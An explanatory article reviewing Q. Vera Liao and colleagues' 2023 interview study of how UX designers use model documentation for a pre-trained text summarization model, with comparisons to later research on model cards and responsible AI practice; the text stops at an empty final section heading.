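# Q. Vera Liao's study of what designers need to know about AI models

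## The question and how the study was done

*Designerly Understanding* is an interview study about what the people who design software products need to know about an AI model to decide whether, where and how to use it. Q. Vera Liao, Hariharan Subramonyam, Jennifer Wang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan presented it in April 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They interviewed 23 user experience (UX) practitioners, all designers, user researchers or product managers, and watched each of them design a feature around a model that somebody else had trained. The practitioners used the model's documentation to find ideas and drop risky ones, but it left out much that they wanted to know. They wanted this information to choose among ideas, adapt a design to different situations, inform users, and argue for users inside their own teams.

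Liao, Wang and Wortman Vaughan worked at Microsoft at the time, and Subramonyam was at Stanford University. Liao is now an associate professor at the University of Michigan. Wortman Vaughan is still at Microsoft Research in New York and says AI transparency is one of the central themes of the work there.

### Building on other people's models

A pre-trained model is one that a product team builds on after somebody, often another company, has trained it. If the data scientists who made a model are colleagues, a designer can ask them what it does badly. A team that rents a model from a cloud service, or downloads one from the public repository Hugging Face, usually has nobody to ask and must rely on the makers' documentation.

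This way of building is now common. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026) searched the code-hosting site GitHub in February 2026 and found 169,314 applications whose code imports a Hugging Face model. They also surveyed 95 developers who reuse such models. The developers named incomplete or unclear documentation as one of the main risks, and they made up for it by testing models themselves and comparing several sites.

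Model documentation is uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, the standard form of documentation, but only about three quarters had any fields specific to safety. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, found that the card of a model built on another is on average about half as long as the original model's.

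In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, then 20 analysts without that training, and concluded that model documentation mainly serves people with technical expertise. One of the experts, a policy researcher, called the standard model card "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what that engineer's client would need. A designer working out whether a feature should exist at all is in much the same position as the client.

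### AI as a design material

Liao and colleagues joined two bodies of research to study this problem. One treats AI as a design material, something a designer shapes into a product as a carpenter shapes wood. Subramonyam, Seifert and Adar (2021) argued in *Towards A Process Model for Co-Creating AI Experiences* that this comparison is awkward. People usually describe AI by technique ("supervised learning") or by behaviour ("prediction"), apart from any setting in which someone would use it. A designer can explore what a mixed-reality headset is good for by trying out gestures and layouts, but has no similar way to try out "supervised learning".

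Yang, Scuito and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating How Experienced UX Designers Effectively Work with Machine Learning*, interviewed 13 people who had each spent at least four years designing products that use machine learning. Almost all of them said they knew very little about how it works, but they did not feel that this held them back. They thought in what Yang and colleagues call "designerly abstractions", simple statements of what the technology can do for a user, such as taking people straight to the task they need. They tied these to well-known examples such as autocorrect, spam filters and Clippy, Microsoft's old animated assistant. The designers who had the most examples to draw on seemed the most at ease.

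Liao and colleagues credit the idea of "designerly understanding" in the 2023 study's title to the 2018 paper and another paper by Yang, though the 2018 paper doesn't use that exact phrase. They define it as the ability to connect what an AI technology can do with ways of producing value for users. They told participants more plainly that it meant knowing a model well enough to use it as a design material for solving users' problems. They also emphasized a model's limitations, because they wanted to see how designers might prevent harm.

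Yang's designers, however, relied on data scientists. One designer would ask them for a gut feeling, on a scale of 1 to 10, about whether an idea was possible. Designers with little access to data scientists seemed to consider fewer ideas and fell back on familiar forms such as recommenders. Designers working with pre-trained models normally lack that access, so they need another source of that guidance.

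### Model documentation

The obvious candidate is the other body of research, on documentation. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that whoever releases a model should publish a record of one or two pages with it. They suggested nine sections:

- Model details: who made it, when, which version, what type of model, and under what licence.
- Intended use, including uses the makers consider out of scope.
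- Factors: the groups of people, instruments or environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: how the makers measured performance, and why that way.
- Evaluation data.
- Training data, as far as the makers can disclose it.
- Quantitative analyses: the results themselves.
- Ethical considerations.
- Caveats and recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted the results broken down by the chosen factors, both singly and in combination. Their example was a model that detects smiles in photographs. Breaking down its results by age and gender showed that it was especially prone to label older men as smiling when they were not, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

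"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists a wide range of people who might use a card, including developers, policymakers and members of the public whom a model affects, but it does not mention designers.

Companies have adopted this form of documentation or made their own. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes for its AI services, which it describes as a guide to how the technology works and the choices system owners can make that influence its performance. Liao and colleagues used one of these notes in their study.

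### The research questions and the task

They set themselves three questions:

1. What do UX practitioners need, and what do they struggle with, when they try to understand and work with pre-trained models, especially when they want to come up with responsible ideas?
2. How useful are current forms of model documentation for design ideation (the early stage of design, when people generate ideas and choose among them), and what is missing?
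3. For what purposes do designers want to understand a model, and how could others support those purposes?

The researchers chose to watch people work rather than send out a questionnaire, because they thought information needs are easiest to see while someone is doing a task.

The authors asked participants to imagine that they worked for a company that ran a microblogging platform. Misinformation was spreading there because users shared online articles they had not understood and did nothing to help their followers understand them. The company had already paid for an AI service that included a text summarization model, and participants had to design a new feature that used the model to address the problem. The authors illustrated the scenario with a lightly disguised Twitter interface so that nobody had to learn how the platform worked.

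The study used a real model, the extractive summarization model in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. An extractive model picks sentences out of the article instead of writing new ones. By default, this one returns three sentences, each with its position in the text and a rank score between 0 and 1 for how relevant it is to the article's main idea.

The researchers decided against using GPT-3, a general-purpose large language model that was available at the time and could already produce almost any kind of text. They wanted a model with well-defined abilities, so that a participant could match those abilities to a user's need within half an hour. This choice made the task workable, but it also means that none of their observations are about large language models. Narrow products of this kind are also being phased out. Microsoft will retire the summarization service in March 2029 and already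 directs new projects to the general models on its Foundry platform.

### What happened in a session

Each interview took about an hour by video call, and participants received a $50 gift card. The first ten minutes covered how participants had tried to understand AI models in their own jobs, what information they had to work with, and where they got stuck.

The interviewer then spent five minutes presenting the task, the documentation and the "playground", a web page where anyone can paste text and see what the model returns. After that, the participant moved to a shared online whiteboard that held two aids.

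One was a modified version of Microsoft's Transparency Note for the model. It described the input and output, gave examples of intended uses, and had a "do not use" section against automatic action without human review in high-impact situations. It ended with limitations, listed as "impacting factors", or properties of the input that affect how well the model works. For instance, accuracy might drop on conversations and transcripts, or on text taken from lists, tables and charts. Like Microsoft's original, the note had no section on the model's developer, algorithm, training data or test scores.

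The other aid was a spreadsheet of 20 input-output examples, which the authors provided to save time instead of having participants experiment in the playground. They chose 20 online articles of varying genre, source and length, ran them through the model, and linked each to a screenshot of its summary.

Participants had up to 25 minutes to design, using sketches, sticky notes or ready-made interface parts, and thought aloud throughout. The interviewer then asked how well they felt they understood the model, what had helped and what they still wanted to know.

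Two rounds of revision followed, mostly in conversation. In the first, the interviewer introduced design guidance as five prompts: how to fit inputs to what the model handles best, how to present its outputs, how to deal with its errors, how to help users understand it, and how to let them give feedback. The researchers had held this guidance back to avoid overwhelming people at the start.

In the second round, the interviewer showed the harms considerations, a list that links technical limitations of summarization models to the harms they could cause. For example, a model may favour sentences near the beginning of an article, and so erase perspectives or misinform readers. It may also work less well on informal or loosely structured writing, which would give some readers worse summaries than others. The authors wrote the list themselves, drawing on survey papers and discussions with two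 experts, because the industry had no standard way of presenting such material.

At the end, participants looked at a summary card. It listed in colour every category of information they had received, and in grey the more technical categories that model cards include but this documentation did not. The interviewer asked which categories had been useful, whether participants would have wanted the grey ones, and what would help them reach a designerly understanding of AI in general.

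### Participants and analysis

The authors recruited 17 of the 23 participants through the internal UX communities of one large, unnamed international technology company. These 17 worked in six countries, and no two belonged to the same immediate team. The other six answered posts on Twitter and LinkedIn and came from large companies, start-ups and non-profit organisations. Fifteen participants were women and eight were men. The paper's text lists 17 designers, three researchers and three product managers, though the table in its appendix lists 16 designers and four researchers.

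All the participants had roles that involved design ideation, and most had worked with AI before. The authors classed six as less experienced with AI design, based on a sign-up form and what they said in the interview.

Liao and Subramonyam first analysed the same five interview transcripts, labelling passages and grouping the labels into categories until they agreed on a set. Liao then coded the remaining 18 alone, drew out themes, and discussed them several times with the other authors. They coded what information participants noticed, used or asked for and what they wanted it for, then mapped the information to those purposes. The paper gives no figure for agreement between coders. This is common in interpretive work, but it means the four purposes rest largely on one researcher's reading, checked in discussion.

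### How far the design reaches

The authors acknowledge the study's limits. They tested one piece of documentation, one model and one task, so some of what they saw may not carry over to others. Participants had little time and no chance to research the user problem, as a designer normally would. The sample leans towards large technology firms and people who already know AI, and designers in smaller organisations seemed to have more say over what gets built. The authors decline to present the practices they observed as best practices.

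The researchers have a fair but partial defense for relying on a single document: they were studying which categories of information designers need, and the document's exact wording matters less for that. But the choice of document also determined which categories were missing. The summary card then showed participants some of the missing categories in grey, and the interviewer asked whether they wanted them filled in. The researchers' counts draw on remarks from the whole session, so a participant who "requested" training data may have felt the lack of it while designing or may only have said yes to a prompt at the end.

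The design suits the study's main purpose. A person trying to fit a real model to a problem runs into particular gaps and says aloud why they matter, which a questionnaire would probably miss. Twenty-three such sessions can show that a need exists and the reasons for it, but not how common it is among designers at large. They also cannot show that better documentation leads to better products, since every participant had the same materials and the researchers neither scored the designs nor tested them with users. The imaginary company had already bought the model, so participants began by looking for somewhere to use it, and they considered whether to use it at all only if they raised the question themselves or the list of harms prompted it.

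## What the documentation gave designers and what it left out

### How participants worked with models in their own jobs

Twelve of the 23 participants said they or their teams used models from other companies, usually to add a feature to an existing product. Large companies also tried to reuse models they already owned. Five participants could not remember where the models they had worked with came from. Liao and colleagues concluded that designers do not necessarily distinguish a bought model from a finished model that colleagues hand over.

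Nine participants said they or their teams had explored large models such as GPT-3 or the image generator Dall-E. They had tinkered with the models on playground pages or tried to define product features around them. None could describe a finished result or a settled way of working. The paper's screenshot of the summarization playground dates from June 2022, so these accounts come from an early stage in the use of such models.

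Designers often joined a project after someone else had chosen the technology. In large companies, product managers usually decided what a feature would be, with some input from designers. Designers in start-ups and smaller organisations were more likely to take the lead. Participants disliked being left out. One said that designers would have to "carry all that implications of a technology choice". Another said it was hard to care about understanding a model when colleagues had already chosen both the problem and the solution.

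A product designer whom the paper calls P8 joined a project after the product manager had written all the specifications. P8 mapped out the ideal customer journey and a blueprint of the service, and only then learned that the technology could not support all of it.

About half of the participants had read some form of model documentation. A few mentioned formal documents for GPT-3 or a commercial AI service, but designers more often relied on notes from product managers or the model's developers. They found these hard to digest, and one complained that they explained very complex things mostly in plain text. Some said good documentation was rarely a priority because their companies were short of resources.

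Many participants had no direct access to the models they designed for, even when their own company had built them. Instead, they saw a demonstration from a data scientist or a salesperson, or received a few examples with the documentation. Two worked around this by putting together their own "golden set of inputs" and asking engineers to run it through the model. Most participants had also worked with models built inside their companies, and they said talking to the data scientists was better than reading documentation.

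Designers still had trouble getting access to models a year later. *Canvil* (Feng, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Liao co-wrote, reports interviews with 12 designers in June and July 2023. All of them worked at one large technology company on products that used large language models, but most could not try the models themselves. One wanted to compare summaries of 50, 100 and 150 characters and had to ask engineers to produce them. Another said this kind of exchange with engineers could take a couple of weeks.

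### What participants designed

Participants came up with workable ideas during the task. Seventeen presented a feature that shows an AI-generated summary with a shared article. Seven explored ways to nudge users to understand an article before sharing it, and four discussed using the AI's summary to help users write their own. These counts overlap because some of the 23 participants considered several ideas.

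The designs varied in how much they allowed for the model's weaknesses. The most experienced AI designers restricted when the feature would run and told users about its limits. Liao and colleagues noticed two other patterns among the six participants with less AI design experience.

Three of the six made fairly simple designs, each drawing the interface around a single example of the model's output. A design that suits one tidy summary may fail on the next article. Teams working with generative models run the same risk. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024), a study of 39 practitioners in 13 teams, each with a designer, an engineer and a product manager, lists fitting a design too closely to particular examples among the main difficulties.

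Two other designers produced many ideas quickly but hardly checked whether the model could support them. One of them, P17, proposed using a summary to identify links with disputable content and explain the problem to users. The model only picks out sentences and scores their relevance, so its output doesn't show whether a claim is disputed.

### Experience and confidence

The less experienced participants also studied the model less. Five of the six skipped looking through multiple examples, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of the six said they had a good understanding of the model, compared with two of the 17. At least two of those three had therefore skipped the examples.

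Four of these six designers had been in their profession for at least five years, and Liao and colleagues stress that all six knew something about AI and were keen to learn more.

The groups are so small that one person can change the percentages a lot. If one more of the six had looked through the examples, 83% would have become 67%. The paper calls the difference in skipping significant but reports no statistical test. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3 times in 1,000 for skipping the examples, and about 9 times in 100 for claiming a good understanding. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference in skipping, but it could explain the difference in confidence.

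The difference between the groups may not hold for designers in general, even if it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers formed the groups partly from what people said in the interviews, most participants came from one company, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Liao and colleagues say they do not mean to generalise from the comparison.

The pattern deserves a proper test because overconfident designers would be the least likely to look for the warnings they most need. But experienced designers may simply want to know more before claiming to understand a new model, because they have watched others fail. A larger study could separate the two explanations by asking designers to predict what the model will do with articles they have not seen, then comparing their accuracy with their confidence.

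The self-ratings may be unreliable. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students rated their own abilities with generative AI before using a language model in a science task. Their ratings did not predict how well they regulated their use of the model or how well they did on the task. The researchers urge caution about this null result, and students are not designers, but it suggests that people's claims to understand a model well are weak evidence that they do.

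### The information participants had

Liao and colleagues counted how many participants discussed each kind of information in the materials.

| Information provided | Participants who discussed it | What they liked | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms considerations | 13 | Awareness of possible harms and their technical sources | Concrete cases and ways to act on them |
| Impacting factors | 12 | The warning about unstructured text | The effects of length, genre and style |
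| Input-output examples | 11 | An intuitive feel for what the model does | No common complaint |
| Design guidance | 8 | A source of ideas and a checklist | No common complaint |
| "Do not use" section | 7 | Critical information up front | Examples of unsuitable uses and their outcomes |
| Intended uses | 6 | A quick start on generating ideas | No common complaint |

The list of harms drew the most comment. P2, a researcher, said that seeing different sources of harm listed separately helped her think about how to design for each one. P4, a product designer, found the harms "a little abstract" and struggled to think of real examples. Many others had the same trouble and did not know what they could do about the harms they read about.

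Most participants who discussed the impacting factors were dissatisfied. The note's warnings concerned material such as transcripts and tables, but users of a microblogging platform mostly share articles. Participants wanted to know whether the model handled news better than opinion, or short pieces better than long ones. The list of harms, which they saw later, mentioned long and informal articles but gave no figures. They also wanted to know how the output would change, such as whether summaries would get longer, because an accurate summary can still not fit the design.

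Participants learned things from the examples that the written description had not made obvious. P2 realised from them that a feature could rank an article's sentences, or highlight them in place, instead of showing a separate summary. Experienced designers deliberately looked for awkward cases. P3 chose a statement about Ukraine because he expected language models to have trouble with sensitive subjects.

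Participants appreciated the "do not use" section but found it too general. P2, for instance, asked what would count as a high-impact scenario. Documentation for newer models is often too general as well. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards frequently rely on broad disclaimers, such as a warning that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how anyone tested the model or what failures they saw. Such a warning does not help a designer tell a safe use from a risky one.

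### The information participants asked for

Participants also asked for information that the materials did not contain.

| Information requested | Participants who asked | The kind of question they had |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 13 | How does the model summarize, and why did it pick this sentence? |
| Training data | 12 | What articles did it learn from, and do ours resemble them? |
| Evaluation results | 6 | How accurate is it on each kind of article? |
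| Confidence scores | 6 | How sure is the model about this output? |
| Customizability and roadmap | 5 | Can we adapt it, and what will the provider change? |
| Output patterns | 4 | How long are the summaries, and which parts of an article do they draw on? |
| Algorithm and development background | 4 | Who built it, how, and with what interests? |
| Governance assurances | 2 | Has an organisation we trust checked it? |

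The 13 participants who wanted explanations were looking for a rule of thumb for predicting the model's behavior on articles they had not seen, and few wanted the mathematics. P12 reasoned that if the model looked for very definitive sentences, it would not work for opinion pieces. People wanted to know about training data for a similar reason. They would expect the model to do worse on their platform if it had learned from articles unlike the ones there.

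Most participants wanted a disaggregated evaluation, meaning results broken down by type of article. P10, a product manager, said he would avoid summarizing certain topics if the model were only 20% accurate on them, a decision that an overall score would not have helped him make.

The six who asked about confidence hoped to block poor summaries automatically. The model's rank score is not enough for this because it measures only relevance, and a sentence can score highly in a summary that misleads the reader.

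Designers would still struggle today to get the two kinds of information that the most participants asked for, about training data and explainability, because developers often leave them out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on what they disclose. All 13 stated which uses they permit and prohibit, but they averaged 15% on the properties of their training data, such as its size and the subjects and languages it covers, and eight scored zero. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 ethics guidelines with documentation frameworks, earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. It found that developers mostly wrote about a model's capabilities and reliability, and overlooked explainability.

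### What the counts measure

Both tables count the participants who raised each subject. These counts don't measure how useful the information was, because people may say little about information that serves its purpose. Only 11 participants discussed the examples, but the comparison by experience implies that 16 looked through several. The paper also describes participants using the note's description of the model, but the tables have no row for it.

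The interview structure also affected the counts. The list of harms had its own round of revision, so participants had more reason to talk about it than about the intended uses. The grey categories on the summary card included training data, evaluation and development background. Explanations did not appear there, but 13 people asked for them, which is better evidence of a need that arose during the work than the similar number for training data.

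### Why so few felt they understood the model

Only five of the 23 participants said they understood the model well. Participants struggled to relate the documentation to their own product and users. They had little difficulty following the documentation itself, so Liao and colleagues do not blame technical vocabulary.

The documentation warned that the model might do worse on unstructured articles. The warning is clear, but to apply it, a designer has to work out which users share such articles, how often, and what happens to their followers if the summary is bad. The model's makers cannot answer these questions for every possible product. The questions also change as the design does. For example, the length of a summary hardly matters until a designer decides to fit it into a small box under a post.

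Liao and colleagues' explanation fits most of what participants asked, but the documentation also lacked facts they wanted. These included a description of the training data and accuracy by genre, which a provider could supply without knowing anything about a microblogging platform. The study had no second group with fuller documentation, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty would have remained. Most participants also had experience with AI, which made them less likely to struggle with technical terms. Liao and colleagues accept that designers who know little about AI might find the documentation harder to follow.

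More recent work suggests that teams face the same problem with large language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, four of them designers, who build products on existing models. They have to judge how well a model performs in their own setting, often on qualities that are hard to define, and general benchmarks do not measure this.

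## Four purposes for which designers wanted to understand the model

Liao and colleagues also looked at why participants wanted each kind of information, because a model's makers can't decide what to publish just from knowing that 12 people asked about training data. Their main result is a list of four purposes.

| Purpose | Participants | Information they used | Information they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
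| Generating ideas and discarding risky ones | 14 | Model description, intended and unintended uses, examples, limitations, harms considerations | Analysis of typical outputs, explanations |
| Adapting a design to different situations (conditional design) | 9 | Impacting factors, examples from different categories | Training data, explanations, disaggregated evaluation, confidence scores |
| Telling users about the model's limits | 10 | Model description, limitations, harms considerations | Performance, confidence scores, explanations |
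| Negotiating with the team | No total given | Limitations, harms considerations, design guidance | Whether the model can be improved, its algorithm, training data and development |

Liao and her co-authors say that these purposes overlap. The three counts add up to 33 among 23 people, so some participants must have had more than one purpose. Participants also used the limitations and the harms considerations for all four purposes, and wanted explanations for three of them. Often, different purposes require the same information in different forms. For example, a designer who wants to block bad summaries needs a confidence score that software can compare with a cut-off, while a reader needs a few plain words about how far to trust the summary.

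The list also comes from a single task that ended with a sketch, so purposes that arise later, such as checking how a feature performs after launch, had little chance to appear.

### Generating ideas and discarding risky ones

Fourteen participants produced many possible solutions and then narrowed them down, a common pattern in design work. In the early stage, the list of intended uses helped P9, a design lead, who said he could extrapolate from its examples to his own problem. Five participants mapped the steps a user goes through and looked for places where a summary might help.

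Designers narrowed down their ideas by weighing the benefit of each one against its risk. P7, one of the most experienced AI designers in the study, started with three concepts she called preempt, intervention and sidekick. She looked through the sample summaries to judge how reliable the model would be for each.

The intervention would have required an extra step from users. P7 thought that getting "literal nonsense" after that effort could spoil their experience of the whole product. She went on with the sidekick, but then realized that people might read the summary and skip the article, as she said she would do herself. The feature was supposed to help people understand what they shared, so even a sidekick that worked perfectly could make things worse. P7 went back to her other ideas.

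The model was the same in each case, but the harm an unreliable summary could do depended on the design concept. An unreliable summary does less harm if people can ignore it than if it interrupts them. Documentation therefore cannot specify one level of accuracy that is good enough for every design.

Six participants were unsure what a failure would mean for users. An accurate summary can still be too incoherent to use or too long for the design. An extractive model could pick a sentence that begins "He denied this", which may be accurate and important but is useless to a reader who does not know who "he" is. A summary meant to make people think before sharing also has to arrive before they share.

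Most participants dealt with this by looking at examples and imagining how users would react. This is quick and needs no technical knowledge, but the result is a guess about users, based on whichever examples the designer happened to open.

The harms considerations helped seven participants think of harms specific to their own design. P7, for example, read that the model may work less well on loosely structured articles and reasoned that neat articles would get better summaries than complicated ones. If the neat articles on the platform were mostly clickbait, her feature would favour clickbait.

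Participants also wanted to know what the model's outputs were generally like, ideally for articles shared on their own platform. P1, a researcher, asked whether the model gave more weight to numbers, because numbers might then appear often in the summaries. Designers usually test whether users like a concept, but P7 wanted a new kind of test that compared concepts by what could go wrong with each.

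Liao and colleagues recommend giving designers example uses that include the user's situation and workflow, helping them discover a wider range of limitations, and developing ways to measure the risks of competing ideas. Microsoft has since made part of this easier. In its current note for the summarization service, it lists specific uses to avoid, such as relying on a summary to turn off heavy machinery, and tells customers to test their own scenarios. The note helps a team rule out plainly dangerous ideas, but it wouldn't rule out any of P7's three concepts.

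### Conditional design

A conditional design behaves differently for different inputs, outputs or user situations. Nine participants took this approach, often by using the model only on articles it could handle or by blocking bad summaries. Others showed a warning in certain cases or let users switch the feature off.

P3, a product designer, used all three kinds of condition. His feature summarized only longer articles. It also checked the quality of the article and the summary, to stop people from sharing disputable content. He also added a pop-up window that shows the summaries in sequence when a user shares several articles in one thread.

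P12, an interaction designer, limited her feature to factual articles and left out opinion pieces. She had asked what length of article suited the model, whether it did better on factual writing, and whether it picked out only objective facts or also people's quotes. According to the note, the model had learned from documents such as news articles, scientific reports and legal texts, but the note did not cover how well it handled opinion. P12 looked at some sample outputs and made an assumption. At the end, she said she did not understand the model well.

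Her guess may have been right, but she could not confirm it from the examples. Eight participants compared examples from different categories, which P2 said could "create a cognitive load". Twenty articles across several genres also include only a few of each. If the model failed on one opinion piece in five, a designer who read three of them would see no failure about half the time.

P12 would have gotten a better answer from a disaggregated evaluation, with results broken down by type of article. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical test with 90 cases from one group of people and 10 from another. A system that gets every case in the larger group right and every case in the smaller group wrong still scores 90% overall.

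Suppose, with invented numbers, that users share 900 news articles and 100 opinion pieces. The model summarizes 95% of the news articles acceptably, but only 20% of the opinion pieces. That makes 855 + 20 = 875 acceptable summaries out of 1,000, or 87.5%. A designer who sees only this average might launch the feature for both, even though 80 of the 125 bad summaries come from opinion pieces. If the designer switches the feature off for opinion pieces, users lose 20 acceptable summaries and avoid 80 bad ones, and 95% of the remaining summaries are acceptable.

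The average also depends on the mix of articles people share. If half of the articles were opinion pieces, the same model would score 57.5%. A provider's overall score can therefore mislead a team even when the provider measured it correctly.

Barocas and colleagues warn that a breakdown can also mislead evaluators when a difference between groups comes from a factor it leaves out. If opinion pieces tend to be longer than news articles, for example, the model may do worse on them because of their length. P12's rule would then block short opinion pieces that the model handles well and let through long news articles that it handles badly.

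Conditional designs also have drawbacks. Users may not understand why some articles have a summary and others do not, which P7 said could create "an odd feeling and inconsistency". The conditions also take work to build. The summarization model does not identify an article's genre, so a feature like P12's might need a second model to do that, which would also make mistakes. In the invented example, a detector that wrongly labelled 5% of the news as opinion would remove the summaries from 45 news articles.

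Participants sometimes decided, based on the platform and its users, that a weakness in the model was not worth addressing. P7 chose to ignore a poor summary of a travel article because misinformation about travel might do less harm. P9 read that the model performed poorly on unstructured text but let this go because he did not expect people on a microblogging site to share mostly articles full of charts.

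The interviewer's prompts about inputs and errors probably encouraged conditional designs. The paper does not report how many of the nine had thought of conditions before seeing these prompts.

But designers also use conditions in real projects. For *Designing Responsible AI*, Wang, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 UX practitioners and eight specialists in responsible AI, the work of anticipating and preventing harm from AI systems. All worked at one technology company, and the UX practitioners had worked on applications of large models. They described restricting what users could enter and what the model could return, often with filters for offensive or off-topic text. One specialist compared simply suppressing results to a sledgehammer. Another said a list of blocked terms was often the most practical choice, because a product team cannot retrain the model.

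Liao and colleagues want tools that let designers test their guesses about which factors matter, and quick prototypes that help them decide whether a condition is worth adding. They also call for standard design patterns and advice on how to build them. The testing tools seem the most urgent, since good patterns would not have helped P12 decide whether to exclude opinion pieces.

### Telling users about the model's limits

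Ten participants tried to pass on information from the documentation to their feature's users. P12 added a notice that AI had generated the summary, a link to the original article, an explanation of why the summary was there, and a way to give feedback when it was wrong. P7 wanted to show users how accurate and confident the model was, although the documentation contained neither figure.

Participants found it hard to turn documentation into parts of an interface. P10, a product manager, was sure users needed to know about the limitations but asked what should change on the screen. He suggested a pop-up with a link to the documentation and a notice that the feature was in preview and might have limitations.

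This would be easy to build but would not help a reader much. The message would be the same for every article, but the reader wants to know whether to trust the summary on the screen. The link leads to documentation that professional designers had trouble applying to their own product.

A more useful message would connect a general limitation to the particular summary. For example, the model may favour the beginning of an article. A designer could therefore use the sentence positions the model returns to mark where each sentence came from, so that readers could see when a summary had ignored the second half.

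Users also draw conclusions from how a product looks. Wang and colleagues describe a team whose users expected a prototype chatbot to do things it couldn't. The team made it look less like a finished product and more like an old-fashioned text terminal. Another researcher at the company found that some people thought a person was reading their messages and replying very quickly. Designers also have to correct beliefs like these, which a list of the model's technical limitations would not include.

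P12 said that designers should ask data scientists questions on behalf of users, especially about how a model affects people. She added that designers have to know the material very well before they can form such questions. Designers cannot ask follow-up questions of documentation, so those who rely on it may pass their own gaps in understanding on to users.

The authors suggest organising documentation around the questions users ask, giving designers other ways to get answers, and helping them turn the information into interface elements. These suggestions address the difficulty P10 described, but they did not test whether users would notice or understand the messages participants designed. The interviewer also prompted participants on this subject, which may partly explain the count of ten.

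### Negotiating with the team

Participants designed alone, so the researchers could not watch them negotiate with anyone. The evidence for this purpose comes largely from participants' answers when the interviewer asked about designers' role in creating responsible AI products.

Participants said designers should anticipate harm to users, explain it to their teams and, if necessary, oppose using a technology. P9 thought designers were probably the best people to do this, because they are used to thinking about users and their circumstances. His example was a single mother looking at an interface that assumes she has a husband. He thought describing the problem in human terms might influence an organisation more than treating it as a business matter. He also saw designers as doing "a small amount of gate keeping", and said they could reject software that was actively spreading misinformation.

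Liao and colleagues often saw participants push back on using the model after they read the harms considerations. This is the closest the study comes to observing the behaviour, and it suggests that a clear account of possible harms can make designers question a technology their company has already paid for. But participants risked nothing by opposing an imaginary company in an interview, while a designer in a real job may face a manager, a deadline and a signed contract.

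The people Wang and colleagues interviewed described having less power than P9 suggested. Some of the responsible-AI specialists could block a release, but UX practitioners had less influence over a project's direction and tried not to look like a "blocker". One told colleagues what could go wrong, avoided blaming anyone, and left the decision to them. Another struggled to get a team to take concerns seriously, so made up newspaper headlines about how the product could fail, after which the team dropped the idea.

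Deng, Balayn and colleagues, including Wortman Vaughan, found similar limits when they reviewed 161 studies for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026). UX professionals often coordinate work to make models transparent, but leaders frequently resist people who argue for responsible AI when it would cost money or delay a launch. Most of this evidence also comes from what people say about their work. Interviews were the main method, and only three of the studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work.

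Better documentation can strengthen a designer's argument, but it cannot give the designer a say in the decision. Liao and colleagues therefore call for organisational support as well as information. They want companies to prioritise designers' judgment of whether a model suits its users.

Designers also wanted to work with engineers to improve the model, so some asked about the provider's plans and about customizing the model, such as by training it further on articles from their own platform. P13, a designer, did not want to design around a constraint that might soon disappear. A provider's plans can matter even more when they include retiring a service, as Microsoft decided to do with the summarization service. P2 and P6 thought a team could also work through the listed sources of harm one at a time.

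Some participants thought the documentation could serve as a shared reference for the whole team. P7 said everyone could benefit from the design guidance. P5, an interaction designer, wanted to learn about algorithms and model types so that she and the data scientists could "use the same language". This explains why some designers asked for technical details they did not need for the design itself. The paper recommends helping designers build this knowledge and giving them specific improvements to suggest to engineers.

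People can use the same words and still misunderstand each other. In *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (2023), 27 UX practitioners designed a food diary app, trained simple models to classify photographs of food, and then prepared slides to present their design to colleagues. Many thought that trying out a model themselves would help them talk to engineers and executives. They most often wanted to communicate the model's accuracy, but none of the 27 presentations reported it directly. Participants mostly showed the model's scores for a single photograph, which indicate how strongly the model favours each label. Accuracy is the share of many photographs that the model labels correctly. The software could produce tables of accuracy for each type of food, but they were in an advanced menu. Several participants opened it, did not understand what they saw, and avoided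 it.

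## The proposals and what later work shows

### Model interrogation

No provider can foresee every product people will build on its model. Liao and colleagues therefore propose that designers should be able to interrogate a model with their own data, questions and hypotheses, as well as read about it.

The first proposals concern examples. Participants learned a lot from the sample summaries, but what they could learn depended on which samples were chosen. Software could help designers collect articles like the ones on their platform, suggest categories they have not tried, and include edge cases that reveal failures. It should also measure how common a behaviour is, because a designer who sees one summary that leaves out the end of an article cannot tell whether this happens with one article in fifty or one in two.

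Liao and colleagues also want interactive explanations that help designers predict what the model will do with new inputs. Designers who work alongside a model's developers can check such predictions by asking about the training data or the model's rules. Liao and colleagues want software to offer something similar to designers who can't reach the developers.

Designers also need a way to test which factors matter. Engineers have tools that split test data into groups and compare the results, but these tools mostly measure model errors. Designers think in terms of users and situations, and may care more about the length of a summary. Liao and colleagues imagine a tool that would let designers define user scenarios, help them find inputs for each, and display the outputs. Without such a tool, P3, whose feature showed summaries of several articles in sequence, had to picture the result.

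Finally, they suggest adding information about the model and support for branching designs to prototyping tools that already let a designer generate a model's outputs and lay out an interface in the same place. With these additions, P3 could have seen how the model handled the inputs on each branch before deciding whether to keep that branch.

The study gives reasons for building these tools but does not test them. Participants worked from a document and 20 prepared examples. The interviewer showed them the playground, which excited five of them, but participants did not query the model themselves. Querying it or reading fuller documentation might have made them surer of how it worked.

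### A larger role in responsible AI

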